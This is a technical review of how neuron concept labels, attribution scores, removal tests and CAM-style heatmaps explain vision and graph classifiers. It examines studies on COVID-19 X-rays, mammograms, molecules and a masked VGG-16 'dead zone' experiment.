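In the severe COVID-19 cases that Khakzar and colleagues present, the top-scoring neuron in the last convolutional layer of the severity model was labelled "consolidation". Doctors expect to see consolidation in severe COVID-19, and the model was trained only on severity scores, so it appears to have learned a known sign of the disease on its own.

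Training also affects how many of a network's neurons get a label. In the CheXpert classifier, 65 neurons passed the cut-off after ordinary training and 100 after training with a weighted loss, which compensates for the rarity of some findings. These counts don't show how much, if at all, the additional 35 neurons affect the classifier's output, and those neurons belong to a different network from the one in the consolidation cases.

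### Does the severity score depend on consolidation?

The published cases are illustrations, and Khakzar and colleagues don't report how often a consolidation neuron ranks first in severe or in mild cases. The mild cases matter because a regression model has no unrelated class to serve as a baseline. If the same neuron also ranked first for patients with nearly clear lungs, its rank would reflect a large weight or a generally high activation and would have little to do with severe disease.

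The chance level depends on how common the label is among the ranked neurons. If 5% of them are labelled "consolidation", a random pick has that label one time in twenty. If the ranking includes only labelled neurons and half of them are consolidation detectors, a random pick has it half the time. Several matching cases from one network are also not independent, because a single neuron with a large weight can come first for every patient, which makes five such cases closer to one coincidence than to five.

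Because the score uses absolute values, the top neuron may be one that lowers the predicted severity. For example, a network could plausibly separate dense consolidation from faint haze by subtracting one neuron's output from another's. Both neurons might have the label "consolidation", and either could rank first. In earlier layers, positive and negative contributions within one map can also add up instead of cancelling. A neuron that contributes +3 at one position and −3 at another has a net contribution of 0 but a score of 6, so it outranks a neuron that contributes +2 at both and scores 4.

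Khakzar and colleagues ran no removal test. This matters less for the last layer, because a standard DenseNet-121 ends by averaging each activation map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. Setting a neuron to zero there changes the output by the neuron's weight times its mean activation, and integrated gradients give the same number if the neuron has zero activation at the baseline. A removal test would therefore mainly add the sign of each neuron's contribution. It would also show the size of the contribution behind each rank, which is useful because the top neuron in a layer of about a thousand may supply only a few percent of the predicted severity.

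The neuron's label is less well supported than its contribution. The label summarises where the neuron fired in the NIH and Covid-CXR images, but the attribution scores come from BrixIA patients. A severity score doesn't outline the consolidation in a patient's lungs, so it can't confirm that the neuron fired on consolidation in that patient. Other findings can also appear in the same white area, and the second-best match among the 14 concepts may have almost the same IoU.

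*WWW* (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024), a later method for image classifiers that shares an author with the X-ray study, also ignores the sign of each neuron's contribution. It names neurons with CLIP, a model that measures how well images and captions match by placing them in a common space. It defines a neuron's contribution as the absolute change in the output when the neuron is set to zero, and estimates it by the absolute value of gradient times activation. These contributions are the weights for a heatmap, so a neuron that counts against the class makes the map brighter. In the four-neuron network of the previous section, the dog cells would have a value of 10 instead of 6, because neuron 4's contribution would be added instead of subtracted.

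Ahn and colleagues observed that the most important neuron for a class in the next-to-last layer had the same main concept as the class itself, but they too show this through examples. They measured only how accurately their method names neurons, using the final layer, where the correct name is known because each neuron is the score for one class. Choosing from about 80,000 nouns, their method named the class exactly for 64.5% of the neurons in ResNet-50, compared with 45.6% for an earlier method, CLIP-Dissect.

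### Medical models with removal tests

More recent medical studies have added interventions. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) studied a model that looks for masses and suspicious calcifications in mammograms. He used a sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It turned the 2,048 values at each position into 16,384 features, which Nakka also calls neurons. He ranked them by mean activation on images with and without the finding. Keeping as few as ten of the top features and zeroing the rest nearly restored the model's original performance in several settings, while zeroing more than ten of the top features sharply reduced performance.

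He also compared the features with the lesions that radiologists had marked. He drew boxes around the most active 5% of each feature's map and counted a match when the box and the lesion had an IoU of at least 0.25. In the model fine-tuned to detect masses, the average precision of the top ten features ranged from 0 to 0.32, and three of the ten scored exactly 0. Nakka concludes that some features respond to irrelevant background and still influence the decision. The group test can't show this for any particular feature, because he removed the features together. One background feature stayed active whether or not the image showed calcification, so it probably doesn't help the model tell the two apart. The main experiments also include no random group of the same size, so there is no baseline for the sharp fall.

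*CADENCE* (2026) includes controls in its test of a model that reads electrocardiograms. The study reduced one labelled feature from full strength to zero in 80 recordings that were positive for the target. The prediction score (before conversion to a probability) fell by 0.62 for left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, and by 0.27 for one-year mortality. The score did not change when the study removed a random feature matched for frequency and magnitude, or a feature for a different condition, atrial fibrillation. The random feature is the more informative control because the study chose the atrial fibrillation feature to be orthogonal to the target readout. This means the feature's direction had no component along the one the predictor reads, so removing it was almost certain to have no effect.

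A similar test of the COVID-19 model would separately remove a neuron labelled "consolidation", an equally active neuron without that label, and a neuron labelled with some other finding. If predicted severity fell by the same amount each time, the "consolidation" label would not have helped identify what the model relies on.

### Detectors that a graph classifier hardly uses

Graph neural networks allow a cleaner comparison, because the path from a neuron to the class score can be very short. These networks classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules, whose nodes are atoms and whose links are bonds. A neuron outputs one value per node, so a concept mask is a set of nodes and IoU counts nodes instead of pixels. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, trained such classifiers on four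 standard datasets. These include MUTAG, where the task is to predict whether a molecule is mutagenic (liable to cause genetic mutations), and IMDB-Binary, where it is to predict whether a network of film collaborations is from the action or romance genre.

They searched for the best label among logical combinations of simple concepts, such as "is a carbon atom" or "has more than seven links". Their score multiplies IoU by the share of the neuron's activation that lies inside the concept:

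score = IoU × (activation inside the concept / total activation)

If a neuron fires on four atoms of a molecule and the concept also covers four, with three in common, the IoU is 3/5. If those three atoms account for 75% of the neuron's total activation, the score is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The 0.75 factor lowers the score of a neuron that responds mostly outside its concept, even if the response there stays below the firing threshold. Xuanyuan and colleagues average the score over all graphs for each concept and define the neuron's interpretability as the highest average.

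These classifiers add up each neuron's values over all nodes, then compute every class score as a weighted sum of the 64 totals. Xuanyuan and colleagues measure a neuron's contribution to a class by its weight for that class. They call this the "absolute contribution", although it can be negative. Multiplying the weight by the neuron's total gives the exact amount the neuron adds to the class score, which is also how much the score would change if the neuron were zero.

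Some neurons detect a concept but contribute little to predictions. In the MUTAG classifier, neuron 0 detects carbon rings and neuron 50 detects the NO₂ group, a well-known cause of mutagenicity. The carbon-ring detectors typically contribute much more than the NO₂ detectors, though a chemist who saw only the labels might well pick neuron 50 as the more important one. At least three neurons act more or less as NO₂ detectors, which may partly explain the difference, since each can have a modest weight while their combined effect is considerable. Neuron 22 fires on whatever belongs to neither a carbon ring nor an NO₂ group, and it counts towards the class "not mutagenic".

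In the film classifier, neuron 21 fires on nodes with at most seven links and is a strong indicator of action films, while neuron 12 fires on nodes with at most five links and is a strong indicator of romance. Every node that fits neuron 12's label also fits neuron 21's, so their masks overlap heavily, but the two neurons push the decision in opposite directions. Suppose for simplicity that both output 1 wherever they fire and that their weights are equal in size. The contributions from nodes with up to five links then cancel out, leaving a count of the nodes with six or seven links, which neither label describes on its own. Xuanyuan and colleagues similarly suggest that the network distinguishes the genres by subtle differences in the size of small communities.

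Other neurons in the film classifier detect nodes with many links and have positive weights for both genres. Xuanyuan and colleagues regard them as poor discriminators. Strictly, this depends on the difference between the weights. A neuron that adds 3 points to each score can't affect the decision, whereas one that adds 3 to romance and 1 to action favours romance by 2. Their measure of importance takes this into account by using the variance of a neuron's contributions across the classes, averaged over all graphs. For two classes with contributions c₁ and c₂, the variance is

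((c₁ − c₂)/2)²

so it is 0 for the first of these neurons and 1 for the second. An attribution score for "romance" alone would be 3 for both.

Xuanyuan and colleagues used this measure to compare importance and interpretability across ten trained models for each of two datasets, MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, a collection of online discussions. The most important neurons had interpretability scores of around 0.5, in the middle of the range, and the researchers infer that important neurons are harder to summarise. The inference is weak because most neurons scored near 0.5, so the few most important ones probably would too, even if importance and interpretability were unrelated. The study also found no negative correlation between the two. The result does count against the expectation that the best-labelled neurons matter most.

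A neuron's interpretability correlated positively with its "correctness", clearly for MUTAG and slightly for Reddit-Binary. Correctness is the absolute value of the correlation between the neuron's total activation and how well the classifier does on each graph. A neuron that is most active when the classifier is wrong can therefore score as high as one that is most active when the classifier is right.

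Xuanyuan and colleagues rejected removal as a measure of importance because so many neurons were redundant. Because of how these networks compute class scores, removing a neuron changes the score by exactly that neuron's contribution, whatever the other neurons do. The prediction may still stay the same, because two remaining NO₂ detectors may be enough to keep "mutagenic" ahead. An attribution score and a removal test that counts wrong predictions can therefore give different results for the same neuron, and both can be correct.

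Redundancy is also a reason to measure a concept's contribution instead of a neuron's. In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) argue that concepts and neurons match many-to-many, and that the best neuron for a concept varies from image to image. They add a branch to an image classifier, train it to predict concepts, and weight the activation maps by the gradients of a concept's score, much as Grad-CAM does with a class score. To measure the concept's contribution, they take its most important neurons in a layer (20, for example), replace their pooled values one after another with the layer's average, and track the class probability. They count the contribution as negative if the probability rises.

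This procedure intervenes on the network and keeps the sign, but the neurons it replaces may also carry information about other concepts. The combined maps are also imprecise. For ResNet-50 on the Broden images, on average, 15.4% of a map's total intensity fell inside the annotated concept, compared with 14.6% for CLIP-Dissect and 11.7% for *WWW*.

### Choosing the neurons first and naming them afterwards

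The X-ray and graph studies label neurons first and then identify which of them contribute to a decision. TEXTER, the method in Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto's *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026), reverses this order. They developed it in response to Text-To-Concept, an earlier method that matches phrases to a classifier's features for the entire image. For a photograph that the classifier recognised as a cat, Text-To-Concept's explanation was "cushions" and TEXTER's was "whisker spots".

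1. Compute integrated gradients for the predicted class, with a baseline of zero, and select the six neurons with the highest scores. The scores keep their sign, so neurons that count against the class drop out.
2. Generate a "concept image" by adjusting an artificial image until the summed activation of the six neurons is as high as possible.
3. Translate the classifier's features for the concept image into the space of CLIP, and choose the three phrases that match best from a bank of about 130. A language model supplies 100 phrases that are typical of the class, and a vision-language model supplies 30 for the photograph.

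Single neurons in transformers rarely represent one thing, so Yamauchi and colleagues first applied a sparse autoencoder and selected six of its features. They then tested whether a classifier would predict the original class when shown the concept images it had produced. A vision transformer did so for 11% of the images without the autoencoder and 99% with it. For ResNet-50, the autoencoder lowered the figure from 92% to 83%.

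Reversing the order solves several problems of the X-ray study. The explanation can't come from a neuron that doesn't contribute to the decision, however well that neuron matches a concept. The sign of each neuron's score is preserved, and the explanation can change with the class. For example, when a classifier mistook a water snake for a stick insect, TEXTER's phrases for "stick insect" included "slender antennae", while those for "water snake" included "slithering through vegetation". For classifiers with a linear final stage, each neuron's score in step 1 also equals the drop in the class score when that neuron alone is removed, so there is little reason to doubt that the six neurons contribute to the class score.

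The names are less certain. The concept image shows what would excite the six neurons most, which may not be what excited them in the photograph. If they respond to both whiskers and cushions, the concept image may contain whiskers even though the cushions in the photograph excited them. The phrase bank also biases the names, because most of its phrases describe typical features of the predicted class. An explanation for "cat" will therefore probably sound right even if the classifier relies on something else. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that the method can't retrieve a concept missing from the bank.

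The main evaluation is partly circular, because it scores all methods by how well their phrases match TEXTER's own concept images, and TEXTER, unlike Text-To-Concept, selects its phrases for that match. When Yamauchi and colleagues compared the phrases with the original photographs instead, Text-To-Concept scored higher, as they expected. They also used a separate model, CLIPSeg, to locate the part of the photograph that each phrase describes, then gradually inserted that part into a blank image or deleted it from the original while tracking the class score. The results for ResNet-50 were as follows.

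| Phrases from | Match with concept images | Match with original photographs | Class score as regions are inserted (higher is better) | Class score as regions are deleted (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the bank | 0.231 | 0.308 | 0.482 | 0.300 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.231 | 0.317 | 0.481 | 0.308 |
| TEXTER | 0.238 | 0.311 | 0.490 | 0.280 |

The region test is the better evidence because it changes the classifier's input and doesn't use the concept images for scoring. TEXTER scored highest on this test for all five classifiers, with its largest lead on a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a self-supervised method (0.549 against 0.508 for random phrases when inserting regions). But for the ordinary ResNet-50, random phrases did nearly as well, presumably because most phrases in the bank refer to some part of the right object. According to the supplement, the test may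 also fail to separate phrases that share a region, such as "cat body" and "striped pattern".

None of these tests removes the six neurons. Because step 1 uses the score of only one class, it can select neurons that add just as much to a competing class, like the film neurons with positive weights for both genres. Removing such neurons would lower the score for "cat" without necessarily changing the prediction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for an aircraft classifier. The procedure sets one autoencoder feature to zero, either at its most active position or at all 49 positions, and runs the rest of the classifier. It then records the score of the correct class, its margin over the other classes and any change in the prediction. For comparison, it also removes a random feature and, because the autoencoder itself distorts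 the activations, passes them through the autoencoder without removing anything. Applying this procedure to TEXTER's six neurons would measure how far the prediction depends on them. Checking the name "whisker spots" would take a different experiment, such as hiding the whiskers in the photograph and measuring whether the six neurons' activations fall.

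## When a heatmap covers image regions the model cannot see

Spatial overlap between a neuron's activity and a heatmap is informative only if the heatmap marks places that affect the class score. The heatmap did so in the four-neuron network, and the bystander overlapped with it only because it fired on the same cells as the neuron that produced the heat. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested whether heatmaps are as reliable in a trained classifier. They built one in which the bottom of the image cannot affect the output, and seven of the eight methods they tried falsely put heat there.

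### Cutting off the bottom of the image

Taimeskhanov and colleagues modified VGG-16, whose convolutional layers feed three fully connected layers, by removing the last pooling step. The final convolutional layer then has 256 neurons, each with a 14-by-14 activation map, and the next layer has separate weights for every cell of every map. They held the weights for the bottom nine of the 14 rows at zero throughout training, so activations in those rows cannot affect the class scores.

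The cut hides a smaller share of the photograph than of the activation maps, because each cell depends on a wide patch of pixels, and cells in the top five rows draw on parts of the image well below them. The researchers traced these connections back and found that a strip 54 pixels high, out of 224, has no path to the output. This "dead zone" covers 24% of the image. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the cut, so it is a realistic classifier.

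The test images have an animal in the dead zone and another of the same kind above it. For STACK-MIX, the researchers joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. The seam is obvious, so they also made STACK-GEN, for which an image generator drew one animal stacked on top of another. Each set has 100 images, one for each of 100 animal classes. They measured false heat by

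μ = ‖heat in the dead zone‖ / ‖heat in the whole image‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared pixel values. The table gives the average of μ × 100.

| Method | Weight given to a neuron's activation map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | Its share in the main pattern of activation, whatever the class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Found by a search for the map that best preserves the class score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
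| Grad-CAM++ | Average of positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting strongly active cells more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the class score when the neuron is removed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | Class score when only the neuron's active area stays visible | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | A separate gradient for every cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

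μ uses squared intensities, so these figures are not shares of the total heat. A uniform map would score √(54/224), or about 49%, and a map with Grad-CAM's score has only about 5% of its squared intensity in the dead zone. Most of the false heat is therefore weaker than the heat higher up. μ also misses some errors, because nine of the 14 rows have no effect on the output but the dead zone corresponds to fewer than four of them. It does not count heat on the other disconnected rows.

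### How one weight per neuron produces false heat

Take a neuron with just two cells, one at the top of the image and one at the bottom, and a dog in each.

1. The neuron has an activation of 4 in both cells.
2. The next layer multiplies the top cell by 1 and the bottom cell by 0, so the class score is 4.
3. The gradients are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages them to a single weight of 0.5.
4. It multiplies the whole activation map by 0.5, which puts a heat of 2 on both dogs.

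The lower dog is as bright as the upper one, although the class score doesn't depend on it. HiResCAM, which Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, introduced, leaves out the averaging:

heatmap(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ Aₖ(i, j) · ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) )

The heat is then 4 on the upper dog and 0 on the lower one. Averaging can also hide a change of sign. If the gradients are 3 and −1, their average is 1, so Grad-CAM puts a heat of 4 on the lower dog even though that cell lowers the class score by 4.

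If a second neuron fires only on the lower dog, again with gradients of 1 and 0, its average weight is still 0.5. It therefore adds heat to the lower dog but contributes nothing to the class score for this image. This failure is worse than the one in the four-neuron network because the neuron itself produces the heat. A researcher who found a "dog" label, a strong response and a bright heatmap all in the same place would still be wrong to conclude that the neuron drove the decision.

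Ablation-CAM would give this second neuron a weight of zero, since removing it changes nothing. But removing the first neuron lowers the score from 4 to 0, so Ablation-CAM would give it a positive weight and colour both dogs. The removal test correctly identifies a neuron that affects the score, but it doesn't show where in the image that effect comes from. In the experiment, Ablation-CAM had almost as much false heat as Grad-CAM.

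Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for a simpler network before training. It has one convolutional layer with V neurons, followed by ReLU, pooling and a single linear layer whose weights for the lower half of the maps are zero. All other weights are random, with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is above 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position is at least

((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/16π) · (τ²/hw) · ‖m‖

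where h × w is the size of the activation maps, h′ × w′ is their size after pooling, and m is the patch of image that the position responds to. The bound is the same for connected and disconnected positions. It is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and it grows with the patch's brightness.

The theorem is weaker evidence than the trained VGG network. It shows that cutting the connections doesn't remove the heat, but it doesn't predict how much remains after training. In an untrained network, the averaged weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the sum at a given position is positive about half the time. The ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, which makes the expected value positive.

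Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, applied the same logic with a different setup. They arranged four photographs in a grid and processed each separately with its own classifier head, so that no photograph could affect another's score. The photographs in two opposite corners were of the same class. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM's explanation for one butterfly also highlights the butterfly in the opposite corner. Rao and colleagues consider this a stricter test than blanking out part of an image, because a blank patch can still influence the network through its shape and location.

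The averaging fault disappears when the network averages each activation map before the final weighted sum. Every cell of a map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients loses nothing, and Draelos and Carin prove that CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps. ResNet-50 and the DenseNet-121 of the X-ray study have this design, but VGG-16 doesn't. Even in a ResNet, the fault can return at earlier layers. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, say that averaging assumes a neuron matters equally everywhere. They bound the error in predicting how small activation changes affect the class score, and prove that this bound is never lower with averaged weights than with the best single spatial pattern.

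HiResCAM's heat is guaranteed to equal each cell's contribution to the class score only at the last convolutional layer of a network with a single fully connected layer after it. The masked VGG network has three fully connected layers, so HiResCAM's values for the connected cells are linear estimates. It still gives the disconnected cells exactly zero, because their gradients are zero.

### From a cell to the pixels beneath it

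HiResCAM scores perfectly in the masked network, but its heatmaps have the opposite error once they are enlarged. They are blank from row 89 of the image downwards, which is 61% of the area, but only 24% of the image is disconnected. The pixels in between, 37% of the image, can change the class score but never receive any heat. The enlargement causes this error, since HiResCAM is correct about the cells.

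Enlarging a map assumes that each cell stands for the pixels directly beneath it. In this network, a cell in the fifth row nominally covers pixel rows 65 to 80, but it can depend on pixels as far down as row 170. The image area that can influence a cell is called its receptive field. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) examines classifiers that compare parts of an image with learned prototypes and show the match as an enlarged map. In most architectures used in earlier work on these classifiers, the average receptive field was the entire image. Draelos and Carin consider enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. Enlargement is a reasonable default, since nearby pixels usually influence a cell more than distant ones, but it needs checking.

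Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) designed such a check in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each bird photograph, they find the prototype with the strongest match and draw a box around the top tenth of its enlarged map. They then alter only the pixels outside the box, searching for changes that weaken the match. If the map depended only on the pixels inside the box, no such change would work. In one example, the match fell by 75%. Because the search looks for the most damaging changes, it shows what can influence a cell but may exaggerate the influence those pixels normally have.

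The same caution applies to concept labels, because Network Dissection also enlarges activation maps before comparing them with masks. If the snow neuron fires in a cell over the hillside, pixels from the pine trees beside the hillside may have contributed to that activation.

Small objects are also a problem, because no weighting can show detail within one cell of the map. An object that takes up a fraction ρ of the image covers about ρ·H·W cells of an H-by-W map. After interpolation, the hottest point lies at the centre of a cell, and a very small object may lie between centres. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimate that an object needs to cover about four cells, two in each direction. They tested this with brain scans and an 8-by-8 map. Pituitary tumours covered 0.9 cells on average, and Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of the scans. Meningiomas covered three cells,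 and the hottest point fell inside them in 46.9%. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because gliomas covered 2.5 cells but contained the hottest point in only 9.4%. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly by changes in the surrounding tissue, in which case a heatmap outside the tumour could be correct.

### Patches in a vision transformer

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and turn each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. An extra class token collects information about the whole image. To apply Grad-CAM-style methods, researchers arrange the patch tokens in a grid and treat them as activation maps. This assumes that a token in a late layer still describes its own patch, even though every token can take in information from all the others.

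The assumption fails in some large models. Darcet and colleagues reported in 2024 that certain tokens for plain background had unusually large values and held information about the entire image. To address this, they trained the network with registers, extra tokens that can hold this information instead. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the unusual tokens to a small set of neurons. Activating these neurons at other positions moved the large values there, so the location of a large value is a poor guide to what the image patch there contains.

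Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, studied where the information comes from, using 100 photographs and DINOv2-L, a large vision transformer trained without labels. They selected background patches that received more attention from the class token than any foreground patch did. In the final layer, these patches received 29% of the class token's attention. They drew heavily on the class token around layers 13 to 15, and their values grew and attracted its attention only afterwards. When the researchers blocked patch tokens from reading the class token, the size of the unusual tokens fell by 76% and their share of the attention dropped to 12%.

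In such a model, heat on a patch of empty wall is a different error from heat in the dead zone. The network may use that patch's token, but the information in it came from elsewhere in the image.

Registers don't necessarily make it easier to locate the evidence for a decision. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that if the network takes its image-level information from registers, the patch tokens may no longer match what the decision is based on. Each model has to be tested to see whether its tokens still represent their patches. One way is to train a small predictor to recover a token's position and the pixels of its patch, as *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) does separately for ordinary and unusual tokens.

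### Scoring heatmaps against concept masks

Some researchers compare heatmaps directly with concept masks. *A Protocol for Evaluating Model Interpretation Methods From Visual Explanations* (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023) proposes a four-step procedure to give a common score to methods that look for the relevant features inside a classifier.

1. Each method selects the internal features it considers relevant and produces heatmaps from them.
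2. A threshold keeps only the hottest part of each heatmap.
3. The protocol computes the IoU of this part with every concept mask, such as a bird's wing, and labels the heatmap with the best match.
4. For each concept, it adds up a method's IoU values above a minimum and divides by the number of such heatmaps from all the methods together.

The last step gives higher scores to methods that match a concept both often and closely. If method A has 60 qualifying heatmaps and method B has 40, all with an IoU of 0.5, their scores are 30/100 = 0.3 and 20/100 = 0.2. A method's score therefore depends on the other methods in the comparison. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas also used the threshold that gave the best coverage for each method and network, which inflates all the scores. VEBI, which Oramas co-developed, did best overall in tests on photographs of birds and faces.

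A high score shows that the hottest part of the map, at the chosen threshold, coincides with the annotated concept, but not that the classifier uses that area. Suppose a "dog" mask covers eight cells in a STACK-MIX image, four on the upper dog and four on the lower one in the dead zone. A map that correctly marks only the upper dog has an IoU of 4/8 = 0.5, while a map that also marks the dog the network cannot use scores 1. A correct map also gets a low score when the classifier relies on the background. *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017), which introduced VEBI, had already objected that scoring heatmaps by how well they cover the object assumes that the evidence lies within the object.

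Large objects also make a high IoU easy to get. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues compared ten heatmap variants on everyday photographs in which the annotated boxes covered 44.4% of the image on average. Grad-CAM++ had the highest mean IoU, at 42.8%, but marking the entire image every time would have given 44.4%. Grad-CAM++ placed seventh on a measure that divides the share of heat inside the box by the box's share of the image.

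### How CE-FAM separates a concept's region from its contribution

In CE-FAM, Kuroki and Yamasaki derive a concept's region from the concept's own score. They measure its contribution by masking its main neurons and recording how the class probability changes. A concept can therefore have a clear region but a negative or near-zero contribution. As in Grad-CAM, the region maps use one averaged weight per neuron. This averaging does no harm in the last layer, because the branch that predicts concepts receives only the average of each neuron's map.

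To score the regions, Kuroki and Yamasaki correct for the advantage of large objects. They compute the IoU with the concept mask at many thresholds and take the area A under the resulting curve. They then place it on a scale from a random region to an ideal one:

normalised accuracy = (A − A_random) / (A_ideal − A_random)

For ResNet-50 on the Broden images, CE-FAM's top-ranked maps scored 0.239 on average, about a quarter of the way from random to ideal. CLIP-Dissect and *WWW*, which use the map of a single neuron, scored 0.220 and 0.180. CE-FAM's score rises to 0.361 when only the best of four candidate maps is counted, but choosing the best one requires the mask.

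There is no comparable test for the contributions, because nobody knows their true values, and Kuroki and Yamasaki judge them by examples. The contributions also aren't specific to the highlighted region. Masking replaces a neuron's average over the whole image, so if a "fish" neuron also responds to water outside that region, the water's effect counts towards "fish". Keeping the two outputs separate stops readers from mistaking a bright region for a large contribution, but it doesn't show that the contribution came from that region.

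### When spatial evidence helps

A network's connections can show conclusively that an image region did not affect the class. In the masked VGG network, neither the lower animal nor a neuron that fires only in the bottom nine rows determined the class for any image. An ordinary classifier usually has no disconnected pixels, so a dark area in its heatmap is weaker evidence that the region had no effect.

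Bright cells are more useful than dark ones for choosing which neurons to test. If the later layers only add up weighted activations, a bright cell requires at least one neuron that fires there and raises the class score. If 60 of 512 neurons fire there, the search can start with those 60. A dark cell doesn't rule out any neuron, because contributions of 2 and −2 add up to zero. If the later layers are nonlinear, the list of 60 is only a guess, since a neuron with a gradient of zero can still matter, as the capped neuron did earlier.

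Heatmaps can also be evidence against a hypothesis about a concept. Suppose the heat for "ski resort" lies on the chairlift and avoids the snow. This is evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on the snow, provided that the method weights each cell separately or the network averages its maps, and that the snow covers at least about four cells. The heatmap should also differ from those for other classes. According to *CASE* (2025), many methods based on activation maps produce nearly identical heatmaps for different classes, and such a heatmap wouldn't be specific to ski resorts. Even if the heatmap meets these conditions, the chairlift cells may have picked up information about the snow through their receptive fields. Painting over the snow and measuring the class score would show whether the snow matters.

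Kuroki and Yamasaki give an example of this use, in which ResNet-50 mistook an indigo bunting, a blue bird, for a goldfinch. Using CE-FAM, they found that "yellow" counted strongly against "indigo bunting" and mapped where the yellow was. When they masked those patches, the classifier gave the right answer, which showed that the patches affected its decision. But this is only one image, and masking the patches removed whatever else they contained along with the colour.

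## What a concept label leaves out of a neuron's behaviour

A concept label describes what a neuron responds to when it fires most strongly, whereas an attribution score depends on the neuron's activation on one image, so both can be correct while describing different behaviour. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found an example in the last block of ResNet-50. Neuron 136 activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, this neuron could fire moderately and get a high attribution score for the dog's breed. A researcher who then looked up its label would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on snow.

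### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations

Oikarinen and Weng measured how much these weaker activations matter. They set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and in loss for every ImageNet validation image. (The loss is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability.) They expressed both changes as fractions of the network's total over all images and combined them:

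impact = (Δaccuracy − Δloss) / 2

They then ranked the images by the neuron's mean activation and added up the absolute impacts, starting with the highest-ranked image. If every image had the same absolute impact, the top 10% of images would account for 10% of the total.

| Images included, strongest activation first | Share of impact, all layers | Share of impact, last block |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
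| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each of the top 100 images matters about 7.6 times as much as an average image, but there are so few of them that they account for only 1.5% of the neuron's impact. CLIP-Dissect, in the version Oikarinen and Weng discuss, labels a neuron using only its top 100 images, and MILAN, which writes captions for neurons, uses only the top 15.

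The figures probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Removing a neuron nearly always changes the loss a little, and because the changes are counted as absolute values, thousands of trivial ones add up. The comparison is also less direct for Network Dissection, which selects the top 0.5% of positions, not images. In the last block, each activation map has 49 positions, so the selected positions could come from between 0.5% and 24.5% of the images. Even at 24.5%, a sizeable part of the neuron's effect would come from images that did not affect its label.

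### Labels built with AND, OR and NOT

One way to make labels more complete is to let them contain several concepts. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept Network Dissection's threshold and its IoU score but searched for logical formulas. The mask of "water OR river" covers every pixel annotated with either concept, "AND" keeps only the pixels they share, and "NOT" covers everything outside a concept. There are far too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search, which extends only the most promising candidates:

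1. Score every single concept by its IoU with the neuron's firing mask and keep the best ten.
2. Combine each of these with every other concept and score the new formulas.
3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

In a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes, the label "water" matched neuron 483 with an IoU of 0.14. "Water OR river" raised the IoU to 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" raised it to 0.16. The gain was larger for neuron 106, which Network Dissection labels "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields reached 0.17. The neuron apparently detects sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was the best single-concept label available.

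Across the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some of this increase is automatic, because a search that can fill ten places from more than 1,000 concepts can pick up accidental overlaps. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that longer formulas can inflate the IoU. Even at 0.099, a neuron and its formula share on average only about a tenth of their combined area.

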